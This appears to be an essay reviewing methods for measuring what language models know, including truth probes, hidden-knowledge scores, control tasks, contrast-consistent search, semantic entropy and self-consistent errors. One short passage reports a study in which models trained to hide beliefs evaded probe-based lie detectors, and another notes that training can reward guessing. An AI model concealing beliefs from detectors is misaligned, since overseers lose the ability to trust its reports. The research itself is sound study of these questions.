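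Davidson and colleagues then replaced the answers in the training sentences with new ones. The models began to produce the new answers but judged both the old and new answers to be correct. So when a model judges the right answer to be correct, this is weak evidence that it knows the answer unless it also rejects conflicting answers.

A multiple-choice question makes a model choose directly between competing answers, but the model can still pick the right one by chance or because the list supplies it. Its choice can also differ from what researchers find inside the model. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first probe was consistently more accurate than the model's own choices.

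A probe can score one candidate answer at a time by estimating from the model's hidden activations whether that answer is correct. Because the probe is itself trained, it needs controls to show that it has not learned the task on its own. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2025) found that probes and output probabilities lead to different conclusions about what models know about language.

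The last measure is whether the model can use the fact in a further task. We might ask it to name the first album by the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk. A model that answers *Definitely Maybe* has probably connected the club to Oasis. If it fails, we need to check that it knows the name of Oasis's first album, because it may lack that fact instead. Asking which city the band came from would be a poor test, since the Boardwalk was a club in Manchester and a model could guess the city from that alone.

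*LUMOS* (2026) groups existing measures by whether they use outputs, token probabilities or hidden states, and notes that researchers rarely compare any of them with what the model saw in training. This is a weakness because several measures can agree because of a shared bias, and without a record of the training text we may have no outside standard for correcting them. Davidson and colleagues avoided this problem by using invented facts.

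### How Gekhman and colleagues measured hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put three of these measures on one scale. For each question they collect a set of plausible answers, some correct (including different names for the same thing) and some incorrect, and form every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. A scoring method *S* gives each answer a number. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to *S*, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

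*K* = (pairs in which *S*(correct) > *S*(incorrect)) / (all pairs).

In principle, they then average *K* over all rewordings of the question. They set *K*\* to 1 when every pair is in the right order, which they call perfect knowledge, and to 0 otherwise.

Knowledge is therefore relative to a scoring method. External methods use only the model's token probabilities, while internal methods can use its hidden activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average *K* than every external method, by a margin large enough to rule out chance.

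Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, three models whose weights are public. The roughly 1,700 questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. The researchers chose these because each has a single answer that is hard to guess. For each question, every model gave one answer by choosing the most probable token at each step, then 1,000 random samples at temperature 1. For 64% of the questions, the reference answer from the database did not come up, so the researchers added it by hand. Another language model marked the answers.

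The three external scores were the probability of producing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of judging the answer correct. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on 2,000 other questions.

One question shows how the scores work. When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma usually answered BMW, probably because B58 is also a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers and four incorrect ones, which made eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

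| Candidate | Producing it | Producing it, adjusted for length | Judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
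| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

By the paper's definition, the probe shows perfect knowledge. But "perfect" describes only how it ranks the answers, since it gives even the top one a less than 50% chance of being correct. A rule that preferred answers containing "Volvo", which is in the question, would also get all eight pairs right. The example illustrates the definition well, but it is poor evidence that Gemma knows who makes the bus.

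The overall results are much stronger. The probe gave a higher average *K* than any external score for all three models and all four kinds of question, and every difference was statistically significant. On average, the probe's *K* was 40% higher than that of the best external score. This is a relative gap, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. The best external score was always the one based on judging whether the answer was correct.

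Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is already present in the model's output scores. In their logic task, a probe ordered 96% of pairs correctly for the smallest model, compared with 89% for the yes/no margin. For a model with 8 billion weights, the difference was less than one percentage point. Their main explanation, a misplaced cut-off, cannot account for the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because *K* depends only on the order of the scores, and adding the same amount to every score does not change that order. The tasks also differ, since Villuri and colleagues had models check a conclusion against premises in the prompt, while Gekhman and colleagues had them recall facts such as who married whom.

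A bigger problem is that the scores of some larger models came out almost perfectly backwards when Villuri and colleagues had them answer with arbitrary letters instead of words. Gekhman and colleagues asked their models to judge answers by replying "A" or "B". Nothing suggests that their scores were backwards, since this was their best external measure, but a version with words might have done better. The definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every external method, and Gekhman and colleagues tried only three. I therefore treat 40% as the gap between one probe and three particular external scores, which a better external score could reduce.

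### Right answers that the models never produced

Gekhman and colleagues report that for 56% of the questions, none of the model's 1,000 sampled answers was correct. In some of these cases, amounting to 9% of all questions, the probe still ranked the correct answer, once it was added by hand, above every wrong one. The share fell to 7.2% when they also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 0.01. They conclude that a model can know an answer perfectly yet almost never produce it.

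Some right answers would come first by luck. If a question has *n* distinct wrong candidates and the right answer is ranked among them at random, it comes first with probability 1/(*n* + 1). The 9% is about 16% of the questions with no correct sample, so luck could explain all of it only if a typical question had about five wrong candidates.

Gekhman and colleagues plot the number of distinct answers per question in an appendix but do not calculate a chance rate. We can estimate one for the spouse questions from another appendix, on how well the marking worked, which lists 314,880 answers to them, nearly all wrong. The three models were given 1,270 spouse questions in the main test, or 1,413 including those set aside for tuning the probe, so there are roughly 220 to 250 answers per question. That is so far below 1,000 that the list presumably leaves out repeats. With that many candidates,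 the right answer would come first by luck about 0.4% of the time.

An average can hide questions with few wrong answers, though. The Volvo question had only four distinct wrong answers, so luck alone would put a newly added right answer first 20% of the time. Many questions about manufacturers may be like this, because few names are plausible. Adding up 1/(*n* + 1) over all the questions with no correct sample, where *n* is the number of distinct wrong answers, would give the number of successes to expect from luck. I suspect luck explains some of the 9% but not most of it.

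A random order may also be too weak a baseline. Someone who has never heard of a Norwegian novelist can still guess that her husband has a Norwegian name. If a probe uses such clues to eliminate all but ten of 240 names, it will rank the right one first about 10% of the time without any knowledge of the marriage. But the model generated most of the wrong candidates, so they were probably plausible already, and such clues would eliminate fewer of them.

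The hand-added answer may also stand out for reasons unrelated to its truth, since it comes from a database and the model wrote most of the other candidates. According to the appendices, Gekhman and colleagues guarded against some of these differences by feeding every candidate to the model as if the model had just generated it. They also trained the probe on wrong answers that the model had produced, because invented ones are often improbable and the probe might have learned to recognise probability instead of truth. Even if it had, it would have scored the hand-added answers lower, because they are extremely improbable, so this cannot explain the 9%.

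The probe's correct training examples are more worrying, because they could have taught it to favour answers written the way the database writes them. Each correct example was the model's first choice and exactly matched the database, while the wrong examples were sampled at temperature 2, which makes unusual output more common. Every hand-added answer is also written the database's way. Villuri and colleagues found a comparable effect when models wrote out conclusions in their own words. For a model with 4 billion weights, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness better than a probe did (0.947 against 0.818 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). Their models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. Names have fewer such signs, so the effect in Gekhman and colleagues' study may be much smaller.

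They report that when they added the right answer, the probability of producing it never newly reached *K*\* = 1, while the probe often did. But this doesn't check the probe, because an answer that failed to appear in 1,000 samples was very unlikely to have the highest probability of being produced.

A better control would add a wrong answer from the same database to each question. For a question about a novelist's husband, it could be the husband of another novelist from the same country and period, provided the model had never sampled him either. The wrong answer would have to be plausible, because the probe could reject an obviously unsuitable name for that reason alone. If the probe ranked these wrong answers first almost as often as the right ones, the 9% would be little evidence of knowledge. The case for hidden knowledge would be much stronger if the probe hardly ever did so. Gekhman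 and colleagues report no such control. The same doubt applies to the 40% gap, because 64% of the questions behind it included a hand-added answer.

One of their results avoids the problem because it uses only answers that the models produced themselves. When the probe picked the best of the 1,000 samples, 23.7% of its picks were correct on average. Answers built by taking the most probable token at each step were correct 21.2% of the time, and picking the sample with the highest overall probability gave 22.3%. So the probe picks up useful information that the probabilities lack, but the gain is small. With the hand-added answers included, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%, but without the control we cannot tell how much of that further rise came from knowledge.

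## Whether a probe reads the model's stored answer

Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked "Volvo Buses" above "BMW", perhaps because it read something Gemma had stored about the bus, or perhaps only because it matched a name in the question. To tell which, we need to know how researchers train a probe and what else could give it a high score.

They start with a set of statements that people have already labelled true or false. They feed each statement to the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole statement. The result is a list of numbers **h**, often several thousand long. A linear probe turns this list into a probability that the statement is true,

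*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*),

where **w** holds one weight for each number in the list, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts **w** and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The researchers then test the probe on new statements.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) did this with Llama 3.1 8B and simple statements on six topics, written by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. The probes reached an AUC of at least 0.96, which means that in at least 96% of all pairs of one true and one false statement, the true one scored higher. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

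A high score like this can still be misleading. If most of the training statements about Oasis happened to be true, the probe could learn to recognise Oasis rather than truth. It could also respond to phrasing that is more common in true sentences than in false ones. Or it could read the truth accurately from information that the model never uses when it answers. Researchers have a separate check for each of these problems.

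### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe had learned the task by itself. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech. For each word in a sentence, the probe had to choose one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. They then set a control task, in which they picked a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and trained probes to predict that tag wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might count as a past-tense verb in every sentence. ELMo had no way to learn these arbitrary tags, so Hewitt and Liang reasoned that a probe could predict them only by memorising which tag went with which word. They defined

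selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The network was 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags, but it could have done nearly as well by memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered its accuracy on the real tags.

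To use this check on a truth probe, we have to attach the random labels to something that recurs. If we labelled every statement at random, no probe could predict the labels of new statements, so every probe would score about 50% on the control and look selective. We could instead flip a coin for each band and label, say, everything about Oasis true and everything about the Smiths false. Suppose a probe scores 88% on the real labels and 83% on these. Its selectivity is only 5 points, so recognising bands could explain much of its real score. This explanation works only if some bands have a higher proportion of true statements than others, so a simpler precaution is to include equal numbers of true and false statements about each band.

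*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) also controls for a shortcut, in this case a state's position in the reasoning. It uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when researchers patch it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

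Some papers criticise the use of random labels as a control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's control is too unlike language, because it gives a word such as "love" a single tag although the word can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective method tested, although other tests suggested otherwise. The paper questions whether the probe alone explains success on random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how short a message could convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that memorises the labels needs a longer message than one that applies a simple rule.

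*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity to mean that the activations encode the property being probed. That goes too far for truth, because a probe that detected what most people believe would do just as badly on random labels as a probe that detected truth, so it would look just as selective.

### What the text gives away

Comparing a probe with a classifier that is given only the input can show how much of the probe's success depends on what the model computes. One such classifier uses layer-0 embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token before combining them.

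Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, applied this baseline to an earlier experiment on conflicts between what a model has learned and what its prompt asserts, such as a prompt saying that Rome is the capital of France. The earlier team used the model's hidden states to measure how strongly each answer dominated, sorted the measurements into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group after seeing some examples. The team took the model's success as a sign that it could monitor its own beliefs. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on only the layer-0 embeddings of two names, such as France and Rome. For Gemma 3 27B, this classifier predicted the group for the learned answer correctly 57% of the time, compared with 48% for the model and 42% for always choosing the most common group. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier was picking up how often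 the names appear in text.

That experiment was about introspection, but truth probes face the same problem. A classifier might favour Oasis over three obscure bands because Oasis is famous, and a probe has to outperform such a classifier before its preference is evidence of a stored answer about the Boardwalk. Villuri and colleagues used a baseline of this kind, and its ten visible features predicted correctness better than a probe did. A large text classifier is less suitable as a baseline because it may have learned about bands in its own training. If it then matches the probe, we can't conclude that the probe was using only surface clues.

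### Finding truth without labels

Training a probe on human labels limits it to questions that people can already answer, and the probe may learn people's mistakes. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to train a probe without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

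CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (*x*⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (*x*⁻), and records the model's activations for both. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the probe can't just detect the last word. It then trains a linear probe to make this quantity, averaged over the questions, as small as possible:

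*L* = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}².

The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the remaining term discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 produce a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, but two probabilities of 0.5 produce a loss of 0.25.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. CCS does not determine which of its two groups is "true", so Burns and colleagues chose the labelling that gave the higher accuracy.

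They also put a series of wrongly answered questions in front of each prompt. The accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. We would expect this if the bad examples suppressed answers that the model could still retrieve. But the result comes from only one model, because the prefix did not mislead most of the others.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss can't single out knowledge. A probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. The probe gives *x*⁺ a probability of 1 and *x*⁻ a probability of 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so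 the loss is zero.

The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that training will find one. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by giving the language model Chinchilla film reviews, with "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. The accuracy of CCS at telling good reviews from bad ones fell to chance, and in many runs the probe sorted the prompts perfectly by their last word. They then replaced the word with a randomly chosen opinion, attributed in the prompt to an expert named Alice. CCS predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's.

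The Alice case is more worrying because ordinary text is full of other people's opinions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the weakness to CCS's assumption that truth is the most prominent difference between the two texts after the word "Yes" or "No". Subtracting the averages removes the "Yes" or "No" difference, but the next most prominent one may not be truth.

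### New subjects and altered wording

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested both CCS and Azaria and Mitchell's labelled probes on LLaMA 30b. Azaria and Mitchell's statements contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the labelled probes' accuracy on a set of common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not fix this.

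In a later, more general paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein argue that researchers can label only uncontroversial claims, and that for these claims "true" nearly always coincides with "accepted by scientists" or "true and easy to check online". High accuracy therefore can't show which of these properties a probe has found.

The failure on negation could lie in the probe or in the model. To find out which, Haller and colleagues trained a fresh probe on each altered version of the statements. If even a fresh probe can't separate true statements from false ones, the activations no longer distinguish them in any form that the probe can use. The team tested ten models from four families. They altered the statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, rearranging the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, translating them into French and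 Spanish, and negating them. They also measured each version's perplexity, which rises as the model gives the text's tokens lower probability.

Negation did not hurt the fresh probes, so Levinstein and Herrmann's result probably reflects a fault in the old probes. The other changes did make the fresh probes less accurate. In Llama 3.1 8B, AUC fell as typos, punctuation and odd word order made the text less predictable. Translation also lowered AUC, even though it did not raise perplexity. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, AUC fell about as steeply for questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form as for the whole set.

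The size of the effect is hard to judge. Haller and colleagues report slopes of −1.76 on MMLU for Llama 3.1 8B and −5.30 for the 70B version. They call these slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope with only one predictor is a correlation and cannot go below −1, so they must have used some other scale. For the smaller of two Gemma models, none of the slopes on the four datasets exceeds its stated margin of error, although Haller and colleagues describe the decline as consistent across models.

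Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is brittle. Another explanation is that a misspelt name leaves the model unable to tell which band a sentence is about, in which case the model may still store the fact but be unable to retrieve it. We could check this by asking the model to identify the band from the altered sentence. They also did not test natural paraphrases, because they found it hard to generate suitable ones automatically, so we don't know how much ordinary rewording would affect their probes.

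Probes only sometimes transfer to new subjects. Haller and colleagues cite four studies in which truth probes failed on new datasets or tasks, and others in which they transferred to tasks that required similar skills.

Lie detectors seem to work less well on models trained to conceal a belief than on models told to lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four detectors on 31 models prompted to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. On 13 models trained to hide beliefs, the two probes and a detector based on token probabilities did much worse. The fourth detector, a judge that read the models' written reasoning, still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney had used the same reasoning to verify the beliefs. A probe that detects prompted lies may therefore miss suppression that comes from training.

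### Changing the activation

A probe could pass all of these checks and still read information that plays no part in the model's answers. Researchers can investigate this by changing the activation and seeing whether the answer changes. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, whose work Herrmann and Levinstein discuss, subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. This gave them a candidate direction of truth, **v**. They asked a model to judge statements and shifted its activations along that direction:

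**h**′ = **h** + α**v**,

where α sets the size and sign of the shift. They reported that such shifts could make the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is evidence that the model uses the direction when it judges statements.

Almost any large enough change will alter what a model writes, so a shift along **v** should have much more effect than an equally large shift in a random direction. It also should not affect unrelated abilities. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) used a similar comparison to measure competence in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*. For each of 14 tasks about relations between words, such as the fact that a laser is a kind of device, they altered a model's representation of the relation that mattered and, separately, its representations of the other 13. A competent model's answers should depend only on the relation that matters.

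A failed intervention is harder to interpret. Davies and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers erased a property from the early layers of BERT, an older language model, but BERT recovered it in later layers. BERT had probably also encoded the property in a form that the erasing method missed.

Retrieval failure makes the test even harder, because if the Oasis fact did not influence the answer "the Smiths", disrupting it may change nothing. But we can look for the fact's influence where the model succeeds. The model correctly answers "the Boardwalk" when asked where Oasis first played, so disrupting the state we think represents the fact should spoil that answer. If the same state also appeared when the model wrongly answered "the Smiths", but did not affect the output, that would be good evidence of a retrieval failure.

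Pushing the model towards the right answer is less convincing. If we add a direction that stands for Oasis, the model will tend to say "Oasis" even if it didn't know the fact, because we have supplied the name. A general truth direction is safer because it doesn't contain the answer. If it helps the model retrieve facts, it should help more with facts the model has learned than with facts it has never encountered.

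### Four requirements for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements that an internal state should meet before we treat it as a belief. All four are matters of degree.

Accuracy means that the state should be right where we expect the model to have true beliefs, since beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's success. Current probes do well on simple, settled statements. But a probe that reads what a model has stored should also reproduce the falsehoods the model has learned, so a perfect score against human labels would be a little suspicious. Herrmann and Levinstein start with true beliefs and hope to extend the method to false ones.

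Coherence requires a probe's readings to fit together. If it measures strong belief that Paris is in France, it should also measure strong disbelief that Paris is not in France, and swapping the two halves of "Paris is in France and Proust was French" should not change the reading. The evidence for coherence is mixed at best. Haller and colleagues' newly trained probes handled negation, but these probes were trained separately on the negated statements, so the result does not show that a single probe would give opposite readings for a sentence and its negation.

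Uniformity, which requires the same way of reading truth to work across subjects, has the least support. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction of truth seemed to differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call this weak evidence against uniformity, and the failures of transfer are further evidence. They want uniformity mainly so that a probe can be trusted on subjects where nobody knows the answers. For a claim about Oasis, a probe that works only for bands would be enough.

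The use criterion requires the model to rely on the state in the way that beliefs guide behaviour. The interventions support this for narrow tasks such as judging whether a statement is true. Herrmann and Levinstein think a broader test is difficult because the effect of a belief depends on what else is going on in the model. For example, a model that informs people and one that deceives them would both benefit from true beliefs but would write different things.

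### What a probe result needs before it supports retrieval failure

Suppose the model answers "the Smiths" but a probe ranks the right answer, Oasis, first. We need to know how often the probe ranks the right answer first for facts that the model never learned. If the probe does this for 60% of the stored facts that the model gets wrong and 15% of the facts it never learned, the likelihood ratio is 4. If both figures are 60%, the ratio is 1, however accurate the probe is overall. Both figures should come from questions that the model answered wrongly, because a probe can score high overall by agreeing with the model wherever the model is right.

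The researchers should test the probe on bands that were not in its training set. They should also report how well a text-only classifier performs, and how well the probe performs on a control task aimed at the most likely shortcut. The preference for Oasis should remain after ordinary rewording. Finally, they should intervene on the state the probe reads to show that it contributes to the model's correct answers. Without that evidence, they have shown only that the activations contain information about the answer, which does not meet Yetman's conditions for a representation.

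Researchers also have to say what text the model was processing when they took the reading. To score "Oasis" as a candidate, they usually give the model the question followed by that name. As with a multiple-choice list, supplying the name makes the task easier, so a high score does not show that the fact was available when the model answered "the Smiths". To show that, they would need a probe that predicts the answer from the question alone. If that probe does not detect Oasis, but the probe used with the name supplied ranks Oasis first, the model has most likely stored the fact but did not retrieve it when given only the question.

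## Whether the same wrong answer comes back

A probe needs access to a model's activations, but another test needs only its answers. A researcher asks the model the same question many times and checks whether the wrong answer changes. It should vary if the model is guessing and stay the same if the model has stored a falsehood.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of a guess. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It replied 3 July, then 15 June, then 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. A model that had stored one false date would be unlikely to give three different ones.

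### Why a guess should scatter

Nothing else about a person predicts their birthday, so a model can learn the date only from text that states it. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained to match its training text must make errors about such facts, and that the error rate is tied to how many of them appear only once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. More exactly, with a probability of at least 99%,

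error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *s* is the share of training examples that appear once, *m* is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), *N* is the number of training examples and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With *s* = 0.2 and 100 million examples, the bound is about 0.18 − δ. With one million it is only about 0.08 − δ, so the simple rule needs a lot of data.

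A model is well calibrated if the answers it assigns a probability of 90% are right about 90% of the time. (The δ in the formula measures a weaker version of this.) Calibration limits how often a model can repeat a guess. If a model knew nothing about a thousand people's birthdays but assigned a probability of 90% to one date for each person, nearly all those dates would be wrong and the model would be very badly calibrated. To avoid that, it has to spread its probability over many dates, so its sampled answers will vary.

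This argument works best for a model that has only learned to continue text. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after learning only to continue text, and less so after reinforcement learning. They also point out that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", which rewards guessing. So the later stages of training can encourage a model to guess and remove the reason for its guesses to vary.

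### Measuring the scatter

To measure how much a model's answers vary, we have to ignore differences in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, draw ten answers at temperature 1 and group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges. The semantic entropy of a question *x* is then

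SE(*x*) = −Σ *P*(*c*|*x*) ln *P*(*c*|*x*),

where the sum runs over the groups *c*, and *P*(*c*|*x*) is the total probability of the answers in a group, scaled so that all the groups add up to 1. When the token probabilities are not available, the share of samples in each group works about as well.

Suppose we ask a model ten times who published the first edition of *Dubliners*, and it says Macmillan four times, Faber three times, Jonathan Cape twice and Maunsel once. The semantic entropy is

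−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.28,

on a scale that runs from 0 to about 2.30 for ten samples. We then ask ten times which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The model replies "The Smiths" four times, "It was the Smiths" three times, "The Smiths played their first gig there" twice and "That would be the Smiths" once. All ten mean the same thing, so there is only one group and the entropy is 0. If we had counted each wording as a separate answer, this question would also have scored 1.28.

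The method can group answers incorrectly. For a question about when BSkyB launched its digital service, a Llama 2 model sometimes gave the answer "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and so wrongly classed the model as uncertain.

Answers that vary from one attempt to the next can also reflect some knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that sometimes correctly names the target of the drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C and sometimes names it as KRAS G12D. Both are mutations at the same place in the same protein, so the model seems to have stored most of the answer and to be guessing the last letter.

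They measure how well the method separates right answers from wrong ones by its AUROC, another name for the AUC we used for probes. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignores meaning. But they designed the method to catch arbitrary errors, and they say it does not help when a model is consistently wrong because it learned from false text.

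### Errors that return every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that semantic entropy misses. They took a model's most probable answer to each question, then sampled 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples matched it in meaning, and an inconsistent error if even one differed.

They counted both kinds in five Qwen2.5 models, from 3 to 72 billion weights, and four Llama models, from 1 to 70 billion. The models answered science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Asking a larger model the same question again therefore reveals a smaller share of its mistakes.

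Next they tested several ways to tell right answers from wrong ones, first when all the wrong answers were inconsistent errors and then when all were self-consistent errors. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and both sets of questions.

| Measure | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
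| Model's judgement of its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the other set of questions | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe, trained on the same set of questions | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy fails to detect these errors almost by definition. Tan and colleagues selected them because the answers did not vary, so nearly all of them have an entropy of zero, and no right answer can score lower. Right answers that also have zero entropy tie with the errors, and a tie counts as half. If a quarter of the right answers vary a little, the AUROC is 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.38. The result shows that such errors exist in some number, but it is not evidence of what the models have stored.

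The probes are more informative, because the definition of a self-consistent error does not guarantee that they will score worse. If a self-consistent error is a stored falsehood, the model should represent it much as it represents a stored truth, and a probe that reads what the model has stored should score near 0.5. The probes scored well above that, even on a question set they were not trained on. Perhaps some of these errors are not stored falsehoods, and the activations still contain evidence against the answer. But the probes could also have learned to recognise hard questions, such as those with rare names, without reading anything about the answer. A probe trained on the question alone would show how much of the score comes from this.

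Tan and colleagues improved the results by adding a probe on a second model that was given the first model's answer. For the probes trained on the other set of questions, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.79 and 0.88. We would expect such a gain if the first model lacked the right content. But in this comparison the second model was always larger, and it may have known more. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, two smaller models with 3 billion weights also helped, but only by one to two points.

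### How the settings change the label

Whether an error counts as self-consistent depends on the temperature and the number of samples. Suppose a one-token wrong answer has a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1, and a single rival has the remaining 0.2. The wrong answer then has a 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%, chance of appearing in all 15 samples. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises the wrong answer's probability to 0.94 per sample. Its chance of appearing in all 15 samples rises to about 40%, although the model and its stored contents are the same.

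The number of competing answers also affects how often the wrong answer repeats. If the wrong answer has probability 0.8 and four others share the remaining 0.2 equally, the wrong answer appears in all 15 samples at temperature 0.5 about 79% of the time. This is because a low temperature reduces the combined probability of several weak competitors more than that of one strong competitor. So a model that spreads its probability over more answers can look more consistent.

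Fifteen identical samples are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. If there is only one alternative answer, an answer that the model gives just 68% of the time at temperature 1 will still pass the test about one time in twenty. By the same arithmetic, raising the probability of a wrong answer from 0.6 to 0.9 raises its chance of counting as self-consistent from under 1% to 83%. The trend with size may therefore mean that larger models have stored more falsehoods, or just that they put more probability on their best guess.

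*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) varied these settings on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. All the answers to a question fell into one group, right or wrong, for 62% of questions at temperature 0.3 and 38% at temperature 1.5. The share was 46% with three samples and 40% with ten. The grouping method made a larger difference. The share was 40% when answers were grouped if they shared enough word pairs, and 79% when they were grouped by overall meaning.

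Later training also had a large effect, at least in one model. Liu compared Qwen3-14B before and after the training that makes it a chat model, and the share of questions with a single group rose from 1.0% to 28.5%. In another family of models, most of the rise came from a stage that trains the model to favour the replies people prefer. But the effect varies a lot, and one training recipe ended with a share of only 0.5%. Some of the increase in Qwen may be an artefact, since a model without chat training tends to ramble, and rambling answers share fewer word pairs even when they state the same fact. The later training probably made the model more definite about answers it already favoured, since it seems unlikely to have stored new facts about a quarter of the questions.

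Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, has a cleaner comparison, because the weights do not change at all. Qwen3 models can write out their reasoning before they answer or answer directly. Althoubi sampled each question eight times in both modes and calculated the probability that two wrong answers to it would match. If *n* of the samples are wrong and *nₐ* of those give the wrong answer *a*, this is

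*C* = Σ *nₐ*(*nₐ* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

If six samples are wrong, and four give one answer while two give another, *C* is (12 + 2)/30, or about 0.47. This is more useful than Tan and colleagues' label, which would put that question in the same class as one with six different wrong answers.

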